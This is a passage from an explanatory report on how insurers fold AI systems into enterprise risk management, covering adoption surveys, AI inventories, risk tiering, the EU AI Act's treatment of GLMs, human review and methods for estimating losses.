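# Managing AI risk in insurance companies: the risk control cycle and human review of automated decisions

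## How insurers manage risk and where they use AI

Insurance companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to set prices, decide whom to cover, handle claims and look for fraud. Any of these uses can cost the insurer money or harm its customers. For example, a pricing model may undercharge a whole class of drivers, and a claims system may reject valid claims. Insurers already have a routine for managing risks, which they developed before modern AI for hazards such as storms, rising repair costs and falling investments. Supervisors in the United States and the European Union now expect them to apply it to AI.

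### The control cycle

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of a company's risks together, under one set of policies and limits. For example, an insurer's home department might cover houses along a coast while its commercial department covers the hotels behind them and its investment department buys the local government's bonds. ERM makes someone responsible for adding up the losses a single storm could cause across all three, which nobody would do otherwise.

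Insurers manage risk through a control cycle, in which they repeatedly identify risks, measure them, set limits, apply controls, monitor results and revise. Storm losses are a good first example because insurers have managed them this way for decades. The amounts below are invented.

The insurer identifies the risk by listing the buildings it covers, with their location, construction and value. Past claims are a poor measure of the risk because the worst storms are rare, so insurers use catastrophe models, which are programs that simulate thousands of years of weather and estimate the damage to the listed buildings. Suppose the model estimates a loss of €80 million for a year so bad that it comes, on average, once in 200 years. The board sets a limit of €50 million on the company's own loss in such a year. To stay within the limit, the company buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers) that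 pays the part of the loss between €50 million and €80 million.

Staff then monitor the position, for example every month. By autumn, new policies have raised the 200-year loss to €90 million. The reinsurance only covers losses up to €80 million, so the company would now bear €60 million itself, which is €10 million over its limit. It must buy more reinsurance or stop selling policies on the coast. After a real storm, the company compares the claims with the model's estimate, corrects the model and reconsiders the limit. The cycle then repeats, often in time for the yearly renewal of the reinsurance.

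The €50 million limit in this example is part of the company's risk appetite, which is the kinds and amounts of risk the board is willing to accept, expressed as limits. The three lines are the people who run the business (here, the underwriters who sell the coastal policies), those who oversee its risk and compliance, and internal audit, which checks the work of both. In its own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), the insurer looks ahead to judge its risks and the capital they require. For example, it might work out whether it could still pay its claims after two such storms in one year.

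The EU's Solvency II rules require insurers to have an actuarial function, a team that checks whether the company has set aside enough money for claims and advises on its underwriting and reinsurance. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. For example, a catastrophe model is wrong if it underestimates wind damage to tiled roofs, and a sound model of Florida hurricanes is wrongly used if someone applies it to Portugal. Model risk is the closest to AI risk of the categories that insurers already manage.

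### Predictive models, generative AI and agents

"AI" covers systems that fail in different ways. Predictive models estimate a number or a probability from past data. For example, an insurer can train one on old claims that investigators found to be honest or fraudulent, then use it to score new claims and help staff decide which to investigate. In pricing, the standard predictive model is the generalized linear model (GLM), a statistical formula in which each factor, such as the driver's age or the type of car, typically raises or lowers the expected cost of claims by a fixed proportion. Actuaries used GLMs long before anyone called them AI, and whether they are counted as AI makes a real difference to the adoption figures.

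Generative AI produces new text, images or computer code. Insurers' uses include extracting data from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports, and drafting emails and contracts, according to the EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA (2026). Its typical fault is the hallucination, a fluent but false statement, such as a summary of a medical report that includes an injury the doctor never mentioned. Insurers in EIOPA's survey cited hallucinations more often than any other risk of generative AI.

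Agents are AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal, choosing each step based on the last. For a cracked windscreen, an agent could read the customer's message, look up the policy, ask for a missing photograph, order the repair and pay the garage. Insurers are at an early stage with agents. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a 2025 report by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, quotes one company that was exploring agents to help with its existing claims automation, with a person still involved. EIOPA expects autonomous agents to have a greater effect on customer-facing work over the medium term.

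Much of the risk from an AI error depends on whether staff can catch it before it causes harm. They can disregard a bad fraud score or correct a draft letter before it goes out, but an AI agent may pay a garage before anyone reviews the payment. An insurer can also connect a simple predictive model directly to its payment system, so the type of AI does not by itself determine how much of its output a person reviews.

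### How many insurers use AI

Adoption figures depend on what each survey counts as AI and as use. The main source on generative AI among European insurers is a survey that EIOPA (2025) ran from May to mid-July 2025, with results published on 2 February 2026. Of the 347 insurers surveyed in 25 countries, nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) gives the share as 65%, with a further 23% planning to adopt it within three years. Most of these users, however, were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal productivity tools made up 64% of the uses that insurers described, and customer-facing tools such as chatbots made up the other 36%.

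In the NAIC's survey of US health insurers, 78 of the 93 companies that replied (84%) said they were using AI or machine learning. Regulators in 16 states sent out the questions on 31 October 2024 and asked for answers by 22 January 2025. The survey went to companies with more than $250 million in yearly premiums or a significant market share, and it covered only major medical and student health insurance. It counted generalized linear models, which are decades old, as machine learning, so a company could be counted as a user even if it used nothing newer.

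Another eight companies were planning or exploring the use of AI, bringing the total to 86 of 93, or 92%. This is the right figure to compare with the published headline figures for motor, home and life insurance, which also combine use, plans and exploration. In *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) instead compare those figures with the 84% of health insurers already using AI, which makes health insurers look less interested in AI than motor insurers. NAIC (2025) used the 92% figure in testimony to New York legislators that December.

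The table takes its sample sizes from Cole and colleagues. Its percentages and definitions come from *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo by the Pennsylvania insurance commissioner who led the survey work.

| Line of business | Date | Insurers answering | Using, planning or exploring AI | GLMs included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private motor | Answers due October 2021 | 193 | 88% | No |
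| Home | Report of August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | Report of December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | Answers due January 2025 | 93 | 92% (84% already using) | Yes |

The rows are not directly comparable because the life insurance figure includes GLMs, while the motor and home figures exclude them. Life insurers still come last, and the motor and home figures would probably be higher if NAIC had counted GLMs. The motor figure is also old. According to NAIC's *Data Call* (2021), insurers with at least $75 million in motor premiums had to answer by 28 October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the figure provides almost no information about generative AI.

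Even so, the motor survey is the best guide to where motor insurers use AI. Cole and colleagues report that 80% of the insurers were using, planning or exploring AI in claims, 58% in fraud detection, 40% in rating (the calculation of premiums) and 31% in underwriting. Nearly half already gave claims adjusters AI output as information, and some used AI to help determine settlement amounts, assign claims to staff or assess photographs of damage. Their breakdown for life insurers is harder to trust because it lists 128 companies as using, planning or exploring AI in marketing, although only 94 reported doing so in any area.

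Among health insurers, 42 had AI in production for fraud detection, 31 for deciding claims and 18 for prior authorization, the approval that some treatments need in advance. Of the 76 insurers that sold individual medical policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, but only nine to review them for denial.

A more recent survey gives a more modest picture of insurers' AI use. *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026), in the trade magazine Risk & Insurance, reports on a survey by the rating agency AM Best of 152 insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on insurers' behalf). Only about 20% considered themselves advanced in AI. Live use was highest in IT and software development, at 38%, while claims, underwriting and actuarial departments were at varying stages of exploring and piloting AI. This is compatible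 with the NAIC figures, since a company with one model in production counts as a user even if it is a beginner.

None of these percentages measures how many decisions AI makes alone. The closest evidence comes from the NAIC, which asked health insurers what share of their algorithms, excluding GLMs, ran with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero and 21 answered 5%. Only two gave a figure as high as 75%. One respondent complained, fairly, that the question was badly worded and asked whether to count decisions by number or by impact. A company where one of 20 algorithms runs without human intervention could truthfully answer 5%, even if that algorithm settles most of its claims.

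### Why AI strains the cycle

From here on, the example is a fictional motor insurer that handles 100,000 claims a year. An AI system settles 60,000 of them without human review. The other 40,000 get human review, which means that a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome examines the case.

Suppose the system misreads a clause about hire cars. A claims handler who made the same mistake would get only their own cases wrong, and a colleague might well read the clause correctly. The AI system repeats the mistake on every claim to which the clause applies. It settles more than 1,100 claims a week, so a fault can affect thousands of decisions before a quarterly review, and the errors are all in the same direction, so they do not partly cancel out. They may also be hard to notice, because a customer who receives €150 too little may never find out.

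The insurer may not control when the system changes. Of the 78 health insurers that used AI, 65 told NAIC that their systems involved a third party: 43 developed systems internally with bought components, 12 relied on a third party for development and ten worked together with one. EIOPA also found that European insurers rely heavily on outside providers of generative AI. Catastrophe models come from vendors too, but usually in numbered versions with documentation, and the insurer can test a new version before switching. A vendor that runs AI on its own servers can replace the underlying model overnight, and the insurer's earlier tests then no longer cover the system it is using.

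Vendors can also add AI to software that had none when the insurer bought it. One health insurer told the NAIC that it periodically surveys its vendors to find AI that they added later, that came through an acquisition, or that the insurer missed at the time of purchase. Another insurer's standard contract forbids vendors to use AI in administrative services without the insurer's written consent. Both accounts are anonymous and self-reported, and they don't show how often vendors make such changes.

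The output of a large language model is also hard to explain. When a GLM produces an odd premium, an actuary can see which factor caused it, but a large language model gives no such breakdown. It can generate a plausible explanation of its answer, but that explanation may not match how it produced the answer. This particularly hampers the last step of the cycle, because monitoring may show staff that payments have fallen, but they cannot correct the cause until they find it. The insurer also owes customers a reason when they ask why it refused a claim.

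These problems existed before AI. A wrong factor in a traditional pricing formula also affects every policy it prices, and insurers have long bought models that they only partly understood. AI combines these problems in systems that act quickly and often. This is a stronger reason to monitor more often, retest after every change and keep better records of what each system did than to abandon the control cycle, whose steps apply equally to the hire-car fault and the storm.

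### Inside ERM or beside it

*AI Risk Management Frameworks* (Poon Affat, 2025) reports on a panel held on 12 March 2025 by the Society of Actuaries, a professional body based in the United States. The panellists favoured managing AI risk within overall corporate governance, alongside other ERM processes, rather than as a stand-alone function. They pointed out that many principles of AI risk management overlap with those for cybersecurity, privacy and financial risk, so a combined approach avoids duplicate work. They wanted compliance officers, lawyers and business executives involved as well as technical staff. They also thought that insurers which treat AI risk purely as an audit matter may overlook ethical questions and harm to customers.

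This was a small discussion between a moderator and four expert panellists, who came from NAIC, Moody's Analytics, Amazon Web Services and the society's own board. One panellist, Dorothy Andrews, was also on the technical team behind the NAIC health survey. The published summary does not compare insurers that chose one arrangement with insurers that chose the other, so its conclusions are informed opinion and depend on the panellists' reasoning.

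The storm example supports that reasoning. ERM exists to add up losses across departments, and losses from a claims system failure draw on the same capital as losses from a bad winter. If a separate AI office sets its own limits, the board may never see the two kinds of losses together. The main argument for a separate office is expertise. In the AM Best survey, 56% of respondents disagreed that their employees had sufficient AI skills and training, and a risk department used to working on storms and bond prices may not know what to ask about a language model.

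In its model bulletin of December 2023, a template for guidance that 24 US states had adopted by August 2025, NAIC expects each insurer to have a written programme for its use of AI. Cole and colleagues explain that the programme may stand alone or form part of existing ERM. Health insurers have reported both approaches to NAIC. At least one company makes its ERM team responsible for overseeing all outside vendors, including their use of AI, while others send AI systems to a specialist review board. Such a board can also work within ERM, provided that the losses it identifies count against the same limits as every other loss.

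## Listing AI systems and rating their risk

The control cycle for AI starts with an AI inventory, just as the cycle for storm losses starts with a list of buildings. The inventory is the insurer's register of the AI systems it uses, including those inside software it buys. The insurer then assigns each AI use a risk tier, which determines how strict its controls are. A system missing from the inventory gets no tier, and nobody is likely to set limits for it or check its results.

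Most of the official advice on both tasks comes from two documents published in summer 2025. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) is guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members in more than 200 jurisdictions. The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), from the EU authority EIOPA, explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. Neither document adds legal requirements or prescribes a form for the inventory.

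### What each entry records

Each entry in the list should describe one use of a system, because the same model can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. If the fictional motor insurer uses one language model both to search documents and to settle claims, the model needs two entries.

For high-risk uses, IAIS recommends a repository of all the models the insurer has deployed. It also suggests that supervisors consider requiring an inventory, with more detail for more complex systems, which they could then check for accuracy and completeness. But an insurer can't know which of its systems are high-risk until it has listed them all. In practice it needs a short entry for every system and a full record for the riskiest. The short entry for claim settlement might look like this (the details are invented):

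| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Settles motor damage claims of up to €3,000 and pays the customer |
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Supplier and version | Language model on the vendor's servers; version number and date of last change |
| Data | Claim forms, photographs, repair invoices, policy wordings |
| Customers affected | About 60,000 claims a year |
| Role of staff | No review before payment |
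| Connected systems | Policy database, payment system, fraud referral |
| AI under the EU definition? | Yes |
| Risk tier | High |
| Last review and reason | 3 March, new model version |

Both IAIS and EIOPA reproduce an EIOPA expert group's 2021 list of 11 items for the full record. The items include the business reason for using AI, the staff involved and their training, how the insurer collected and prepared the data, why it chose this type of algorithm over others, what level of performance it considers satisfactory, and how it protects the model from manipulation. For high-impact uses, the group also wanted insurers to keep the training data and all the settings, including the starting values of the random number generator, so that someone else could rebuild the model. EIOPA presents the list as an illustration and does not require insurers to follow it.

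The list suits a model the insurer builds itself. An insurer that rents a language model cannot record the model's training data, and none of the 11 items covers the supplier's name or the version in use. Where storing the training data is too burdensome, the expert group accepted other measures that keep a model auditable. For a rented model, the insurer can record what it controls or observes, such as the version, the written instructions it gives the model, the documents the model can access and the results of its own tests.

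### Finding AI that nobody listed

Department heads can usually name the AI systems they commissioned but are less likely to know about AI that came with other software. Sakthivel (2025), in a framework for the life insurance trade associations LIMRA and LOMA, calls this "inadvertent AI" and gives Microsoft's Copilot and Salesforce's Einstein as examples. Sakthivel advises insurers to ask each vendor whether the vendor, or any company it relies on, uses AI in the product or to develop the product. Under the framework, a vendor that does not disclose its AI gets three risk points, the maximum.

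A vendor that says its product uses no AI may only mean that it contains no chatbot. It is safer to ask whether any part of the software scores, ranks, predicts, writes text or makes decisions. The insurer should ask again at each renewal and read the notes that come with updates.

Sakthivel's framework also has a weakness here. Its decision tree rates AI inside third-party software as minimal risk, mainly because such features usually help staff write and search. That is reasonable for a word processor, but a claims platform may gain a feature that decides which claims to pay at once and which to delay. The source of a feature doesn't show how much harm it can do. Sakthivel's separate scoring table for embedded AI handles this better because it gives three points to a feature that makes decisions without human oversight. An insurer that uses both should follow the scoring table when they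 disagree.

Staff can also bring in AI themselves. For example, a claims handler might paste a medical report into a public chatbot to get a summary. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, as cited by IAIS, warns about such uploads and recommends clear rules for staff, awareness campaigns and software that stops confidential data from leaving the company. That software's logs, web traffic records and expense claims for AI subscriptions can help complete the inventory. None of these will reveal a summary made on a personal phone, so the insurer also has to ask its staff. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the company promises not to punish past use and offers an approved tool that does the same job.

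### When to update an entry

EIOPA expects insurers to review their approach to AI regularly, especially when the number, type or importance of their systems changes. An insurer should update a system's entry and reconsider its risk tier whenever it changes the model, the data, the customers affected or the role of staff. It should do the same after a serious error or a run of complaints, which may show that the first rating was too low.

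A change of use is easy to miss because it can happen without technical work. Suppose the head of claims raises the payment limit of the settlement system from €3,000 to €5,000. The software is the same, so IT has nothing to report, but the system now settles larger claims that nobody has tested it on. The person who can change the limit should therefore also be responsible for updating the system's entry.

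The IAIS notes that when a model can recalibrate itself, it moves away from the last version the insurer approved, which may introduce bias. The model's entry in the list should state how far it may move before it needs a new approval. The insurer should keep a system's entry after retiring the system, because customers may still complain about decisions made while it was running.

### The dispute over what counts as AI

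An insurer listing its AI systems must decide whether to include its pricing formulas. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. On a broad reading, this definition covers generalized linear models (GLMs). The question matters most in life and health insurance, where the Act treats AI for pricing and risk assessment of individuals as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, according to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE).

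DAV (2026), the German Association of Actuaries, makes the most detailed case for leaving GLMs out. It argues that a GLM has no autonomy, because experts write its equation and the computer only applies it. Nor does a GLM adapt, because the equation stays the same until actuaries estimate it again and approve the result. Finally, DAV denies that a GLM infers anything in the sense of the Act, because each output follows from the equation in a way that anyone can reproduce. Its example estimates μ, the number of claims a driver makes in a year:

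log(μ) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × annual mileage + 0.18 × regional class + 0.14 × vehicle class

For a driver aged 40 with an annual mileage of 12,000, in regional class 3 and vehicle class 4, the right-hand side comes to −2.86. This gives μ = 0.057, or 5.7 claims a year for every 100 such drivers. Being ten years older multiplies the claim rate by e^(−0.25), or 0.78, lowering it to 4.5 per 100 drivers. Moving up one regional class multiplies the rate by e^(0.18), or 1.20.

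DAV also fitted a neural network to the same data. The network's estimates varied irregularly, in places rising and falling with age for no evident reason. The data were artificial and DAV did not compare the accuracy of the two models, so the example shows only that the GLM is easier to read.

The argument is stronger on explainability than on autonomy or adaptation. The Act says only that an AI system *may* adapt, so a fixed model can still qualify, and insurers can keep a neural network fixed between updates too. Experts choose a GLM's factors, but the size of each effect comes from the data, as it does in machine learning. The remaining question is whether a model people can read needs the same safeguards as one they cannot. DAV makes a good practical point that if both kinds carry the same regulatory burden, insurers lose a reason to choose the readable one.

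European Commission guidelines exclude linear and logistic regression from the definition because these methods do not go beyond basic data processing. Both are special cases of the GLM, and DAV wants the exclusion to cover the whole family. According to AAE (2026), the guidelines already exclude GLMs. But six months earlier, in AAE (2025), a working group of the association had asked EIOPA to confirm this, so the guidelines are less clear than AAE (2026) suggests.

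In its Opinion, EIOPA adopted the AI Act's definition of AI and left further clarification to the Commission. But it added that insurance law requires adequate and proportionate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI. An insurer whose GLM falls outside the Act must therefore still test it, document it and make someone responsible for it. The actuaries do not dispute this, but they object that the Act would add a second set of duties to controls they consider sufficient.

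EIOPA has since agreed with them on the high-risk class. In April 2026 it proposed exempting life and health systems that rely solely on GLMs or generalized additive models (GAMs) and operate under human supervision. A GAM is a GLM in which the effect of a factor such as age can follow a curve. Faccendini, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026) quote the proposed wording in *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all'AI Act*. Among other reasons, EIOPA argued that GLMs are not autonomous and have been in use since the 1980s, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026).

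The dispute was still unresolved in July. The Commission had published draft guidelines on the high-risk class on 19 May and taken comments until 23 June, according to Lehtmets (2026). On 10 July EIOPA sent the Commission a second letter, *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), and four days later Hadjistyllis was still listing the exclusion among the actuaries' demands. Even final guidelines would not settle the dispute, because they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, as the European Commission (2026) states in the draft.

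The word "solely" in EIOPA's proposal leaves many mixed systems outside the exemption, such as those in which a GLM calculates the expected cost of a policy and a machine learning model then adjusts the price. In its reply to EIOPA's consultation in May 2025, AAE (2025) asked for guidance on GLMs inside more complex or partly automated systems. It also acknowledged that automated claims handling and property and casualty pricing, including for motor cover, can pose significant risks. BETTER FINANCE, which represents life insurance policyholders, wants a proper risk assessment of every AI system in insurance.

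IAIS faced the same objection when it consulted on its paper. Respondents said that its definition of AI, which was taken from the OECD and closely resembles the EU's, could cover long-standing models. In its *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper*, IAIS kept the definition but encouraged insurers to decide for themselves which models need more attention. The final paper also advises insurers to check whether models they do not call AI carry the new risks of AI.

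The motor insurer's simplest option is to list every model that affects customers or the company's finances, including GLMs, and to record the legal classification in a separate field. If the Commission or a court changes the definition, the insurer only has to update that field. It will also be ready for supervisors who classify models differently, as the NAIC did when it treated GLMs as machine learning in its health survey.

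### AI in the risk register

Insurers keep the inventory of AI systems alongside an older document, the risk register, which lists what could go wrong across the company, with an owner and controls for each risk. They can enter AI in the register either as a separate category, like underwriting risk or cyber risk, or as a cause of those existing risks. IAIS similarly allows the written policies behind the register to cover AI separately or within model risk. In either case, it wants risk managers, compliance staff and auditors to agree on what counts as an AI-related risk.

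The table treats AI as a cause. Several of the examples come from the IAIS list of AI risks, and the others are illustrations.

| Existing risk | How AI could cause a loss |
|---|---|
| Underwriting | A pricing model fails to adapt to a changing market and undercharges |
| Operational | The claims system misreads the hire-car clause on every claim |
| Conduct | A model charges loyal customers more because they are unlikely to leave |
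| Legal | Biased training data leads to unlawful discrimination |
| Cyber | An attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns |
| Supplier | One vendor's failure stops several systems at once |
| Strategic | Rivals price more accurately and attract the safest drivers |

If the insurer records AI as a cause, back payments for the hire-car fault count against the same operational limit as a payroll error or a burst pipe. The head of claims also remains responsible for claims, whether a person or a program handles them. But this method can hide what the systems have in common. Suppose the insurer's claims system, fraud model and customer chatbot all run on one vendor's language model. They appear in three rows with three owners, and each owner may consider the vendor a modest risk. Nobody sees that a single faulty update could affect all three systems.

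A separate AI category makes that shared dependence visible. It also gives the board one place to see how much AI the company uses and whether it has enough people who understand the technology. But most of the losses in the table would then belong in two categories. The company would count a loss twice if staff entered it in both, and would miss it if each department assumed the other had entered it. Department heads may also start to see errors in their own systems as the AI team's problem.

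An insurer can record losses under its existing risks and add the inventory number of the AI system involved. Risk staff can then filter the risk register by system or vendor to see the combined exposure, and each loss still counts only once. Dependence on a shared vendor should have its own row under supplier risk, because no single department is responsible for it.

### The criteria for a rating

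EIOPA describes the rating as the first of two steps. The insurer assesses the possible impact of each system on customers and on itself, briefly where the impact is clearly small and more thoroughly where it may be large. It then chooses controls to match. Under this principle of proportionality, EIOPA's expectations for a system with little impact are "very limited". AAE points out that proportionality concerns both the size and complexity of the insurer and the effect on customers. A small insurer may reasonably have a simpler committee structure than a large one, but a customer who loses cover through a faulty model suffers the same harm at either company.

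IAIS lists 16 criteria. The table sets them beside EIOPA's, which appear here in the same three groups for comparison.

| Group | IAIS criteria | EIOPA criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on customers | Type of decision; unlawful discrimination; fairness; number and type of customers; line of business; ease of reversal and redress | Harm to the individual, including discrimination; number of customers, including vulnerable ones; customer-facing or internal use; need for personal data such as age; cover that is compulsory or important for financial inclusion |
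| Effect on the insurer | Disruption of core business; financial impact; legal impact | Business continuity; financial position; legal obligations; reputation |
| Properties of the system | Insurer's knowledge and resources; ability to recalibrate itself; data quality; explainability; human part in the final decision; missing data; reliance on a few suppliers | Autonomy; scale of data processing; sensitivity of the data |

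The two lists agree on the main points, including the line of business. The line of business matters to a motor insurer because the law requires drivers to have liability cover, so they cannot avoid a faulty pricing model by going uninsured. The IAIS list covers the technology in more detail and includes how easily the insurer can reverse a decision, which EIOPA's main list omits. EIOPA adds reputation and data sensitivity. Neither body gives weights or thresholds, and IAIS says its list is not a checklist.

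Some of the IAIS criteria describe safeguards as well as dangers. An insurer with a good complaints process and skilled staff would get a lower risk rating than one without them, even if both used the same system. This can lead an insurer to remove a safeguard it still needs. Suppose it rates a claims system as high-risk and therefore has staff review every refusal. At the next rating, the system scores lower because of the review, so the insurer drops the review and the original risk returns. To avoid this, the insurer should base the rating on the harm the system could do without controls, and separately record the risk that remains with them.

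The Commission's draft guidelines on the EU's high-risk class take the same approach. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not change a system's classification, but is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

### When human oversight can make up for a poor explanation

IAIS uses explainability as a criterion for rating risk, while EIOPA treats it mainly as a control. Both accept that some useful systems are hard to explain. For example, an insurer cannot fully explain how a model estimated repair costs from photographs of a damaged car. For systems that process images, video or text, EIOPA allows insurers to compensate with other measures, such as stronger human oversight or better data management, but only if no suitable alternative exists. An insurer should therefore first consider a more explainable model, or use the complex one only to challenge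 and refine a traditional one.

Human review makes up for a model's opacity only if the reviewer can judge the result without an explanation of how the model reached it. An experienced assessor can check a model's repair estimate by making their own from the same photographs, so it matters little how the model worked. But when an opaque pricing model combines 200 factors to set a premium of €640, an underwriter who sees only the premium and the customer's details has no independent way to tell whether €590 would have been right. The underwriter's signature would satisfy a rule that requires human involvement, but it would add almost no protection.

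Neither document includes the reverse rule, that a good explanation can replace human oversight, but IAIS asks insurers and supervisors to assess all the measures for a system together, which would allow this. Insurers already work this way with GLMs. An actuary examines and approves the formula, which is then used to price thousands of policies without anyone checking each one. Hadjistyllis asks the Commission to accept such approval by the actuarial function as meaningful human oversight. That is reasonable for errors in the formula, since the actuary can see every factor, but approving the formula won't catch a wrong mileage on one customer's form.

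When an AI system has influenced a decision with a material effect on a customer, EIOPA expects the insurer to explain that influence on request in simple, non-technical language, even if the claims department has a human reviewer. For the photograph model, the insurer might explain that software estimated the repair cost from the pictures, list the parts it marked for replacement, and tell the customer how to send a garage's estimate instead.

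### Three systems rated

The fictional insurer rates three of its systems. Document search helps staff find policy wordings and old letters. Claim settlement pays claims without human review. Fraud referral scores incoming claims and sends about 2,000 a year to investigators, who decide how to handle them. The insurer scores each system from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe) on seven factors from the IAIS and EIOPA lists. An average below 1 puts a system in the low tier, from 1 to just under 2 in the medium tier, and 2 or more in the high tier. The scores and thresholds are invented.

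| Factor | Document search | Claim settlement | Fraud referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to one customer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Number of customers affected | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing the harm | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Financial or legal effect on the insurer | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Disruption if the system fails | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Difficulty of explaining results | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **2.4** | **1.4** |
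| Tier by average | Low | High | Medium |
| Tier if any severe factor decides | Low | High | High |

The ratings of document search and claim settlement are unsurprising, and IAIS uses almost the same pair to illustrate low and high risk. Fraud referral is harder to rate. It affects few customers and takes no final decisions, so most of its scores are low. But an honest customer it wrongly flags may wait months for payment while being investigated as a suspect, and a record of suspected fraud may make it harder to get cover elsewhere. If the model flags people from certain districts more often, this may also be unlawful discrimination. The insurer gave this factor the maximum score, but the average still puts the system in the medium tier.

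Sakthivel's method for life insurers adds up six scores of 0 to 3, so low scores can offset a high one. A total of 7 to 10 means "limited" risk and 11 to 14 means "high". In the framework's worked example, a system gets the maximum of 3 for its impact on people but counts as limited because its total is only 10. The framework's decision tree classes fraud detection as high-risk, but its points total of 9 makes it limited. Sakthivel explains the limited rating by saying that the system only makes suggestions to humans, which assumes that they will notice when a suggestion is wrong.

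Adding more factors could make a severe harm even harder to see in the average score. A single score of 3 contributes 0.43 to the average with seven factors, but would contribute only 0.19 with all 16 IAIS criteria.

The insurer can correct this by letting any severe factor set the tier, whatever the other scores. Fraud referral then moves to the high tier, and the other two systems stay where they were. The average is still useful for ranking systems within a tier, for example to decide which to test first.

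If staff give a 3 too readily, however, this rule puts nearly every system in the high tier, and the insurer spends as much effort on document search as on fraud detection. So the insurer needs a written definition of "severe" for each factor. For harm to one customer, it could be the loss of compulsory cover, an accusation of dishonesty, or a delay or loss that the customer could not bear. It also makes sense for a severe score to set the tier by itself only when it concerns effects on customers or on the insurer. A completely opaque model that sorts internal mail would score 3 for explainability, but it could do little damage. Opacity and autonomy make errors harder to catch, so a severe score on either could instead raise the tier by one level.

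At this insurer, systems in the high tier need the full 11-item record, and those in the low tier need only the short entry. Document search can stay in the low tier as long as staff use it only to find documents, which they then read themselves. If the vendor adds a feature that summarizes policy wordings and claims handlers start relying on it to decide what a policy covers, an error in a summary could affect thousands of customers. The insurer would then have to open a new entry for that use and rate the risk again.

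## Estimating losses, setting limits and testing capital

An insurer needs to estimate how much money it could lose if a system fails, because the system's risk tier doesn't show this. It can then compare the estimate with a limit and with its capital.

### What the surveys of risk rankings measure

Insurers have recorded few AI losses, so most published figures on the size of the risk are opinions. In CSFI's *Insurance Banana Skins 2025* (2025), a survey by a financial think tank, AI ranked second of 23 risks, behind cyber crime and up from seventh in 2023. The 698 respondents, from 42 territories, scored each risk from 1 to 5 for severity.

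Senior risk staff are more worried about AI in the long term than in the short term. Bean and Hall (2026), in *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results*, asked more than 100 chief risk officers, chief actuaries and other senior people which single risk would affect their organization most. Only 8% chose AI for 2026, but 27% chose it for three or more years ahead, more than any other risk. Consultants raised the 27% figure, as 53% of them chose AI, compared with 18% of people at property and casualty insurers. Li, in *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey*, reports that AI ranked first among 17 risks in the full sample of 350, which includes less senior staff.

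AI is not among the five near-term risks that chief risk officers named most often in EY and IIF's *The new shape of risk* (2026). Cybersecurity came first, at 80%, and third-party risk fourth, at 40%. Some AI risk may be counted as third-party risk, because a failure at an AI vendor is both. Insurance Business' *ORX*, a news report on a survey by the operational risk association ORX, also ranks cyber and third-party risk first for 2026, and lists AI-enabled attacks among the main drivers. The New Zealand Society of Actuaries' *Enterprise Risk Management Report* (2025) found AI on the emerging-risk lists of all nine insurers it interviewed.

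These rankings measure concern about AI rather than the losses it could cause. The definition in Bean and Hall's survey also covers harm from AI to "individuals, businesses, ecosystems, or economies", so a respondent may have been thinking of mass unemployment rather than a faulty claims system. The rankings are a good reason to put AI on the board's agenda, but an insurer cannot derive a limit in euros from them.

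### Four ways to estimate a loss

A short history without losses is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the true chance of a serious fault is 25% a year, an insurer has a 42% chance of going three years without one (0.75³). Even if the yearly chance were 63%, one insurer in 20 would go three years without a serious fault.

NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2025) accepts a qualitative assessment where quantitative methods are not well established, as with some operational risks. But a rough estimate of the loss is more useful than a rating of "moderate", and insurers can produce one in four ways.

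**Scenarios.** A scenario describes step by step how one failure would happen and estimates how many claims it would affect, what each error would cost and how long the fault would last. Insurers can start from existing scenarios. Their loss-data consortium, ORIC, has a library of more than 180 detailed ones, according to *Best operational risk initiative*. However, scenarios cover only failures that somebody has thought of, and a detailed story can seem more likely than it is.

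Experts who know the system give a low, a middle and a high value for each number. They should do this separately, before any discussion, so that the most senior person's figure doesn't influence the others. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and with a new technology they have had few chances to compare their estimates with actual results.

**Near misses** are faults that someone caught before they did harm, such as a misread clause that a tester noticed the day before launch. Suppose the insurer records five a year and thinks each had a 5% chance of slipping through. It would then expect 0.25 escaped faults a year, or one every four years. But the 5% is a guess, and the count depends on how willingly staff report. A fall from five near misses to two may mean that the system has improved or that staff are reporting fewer of them.

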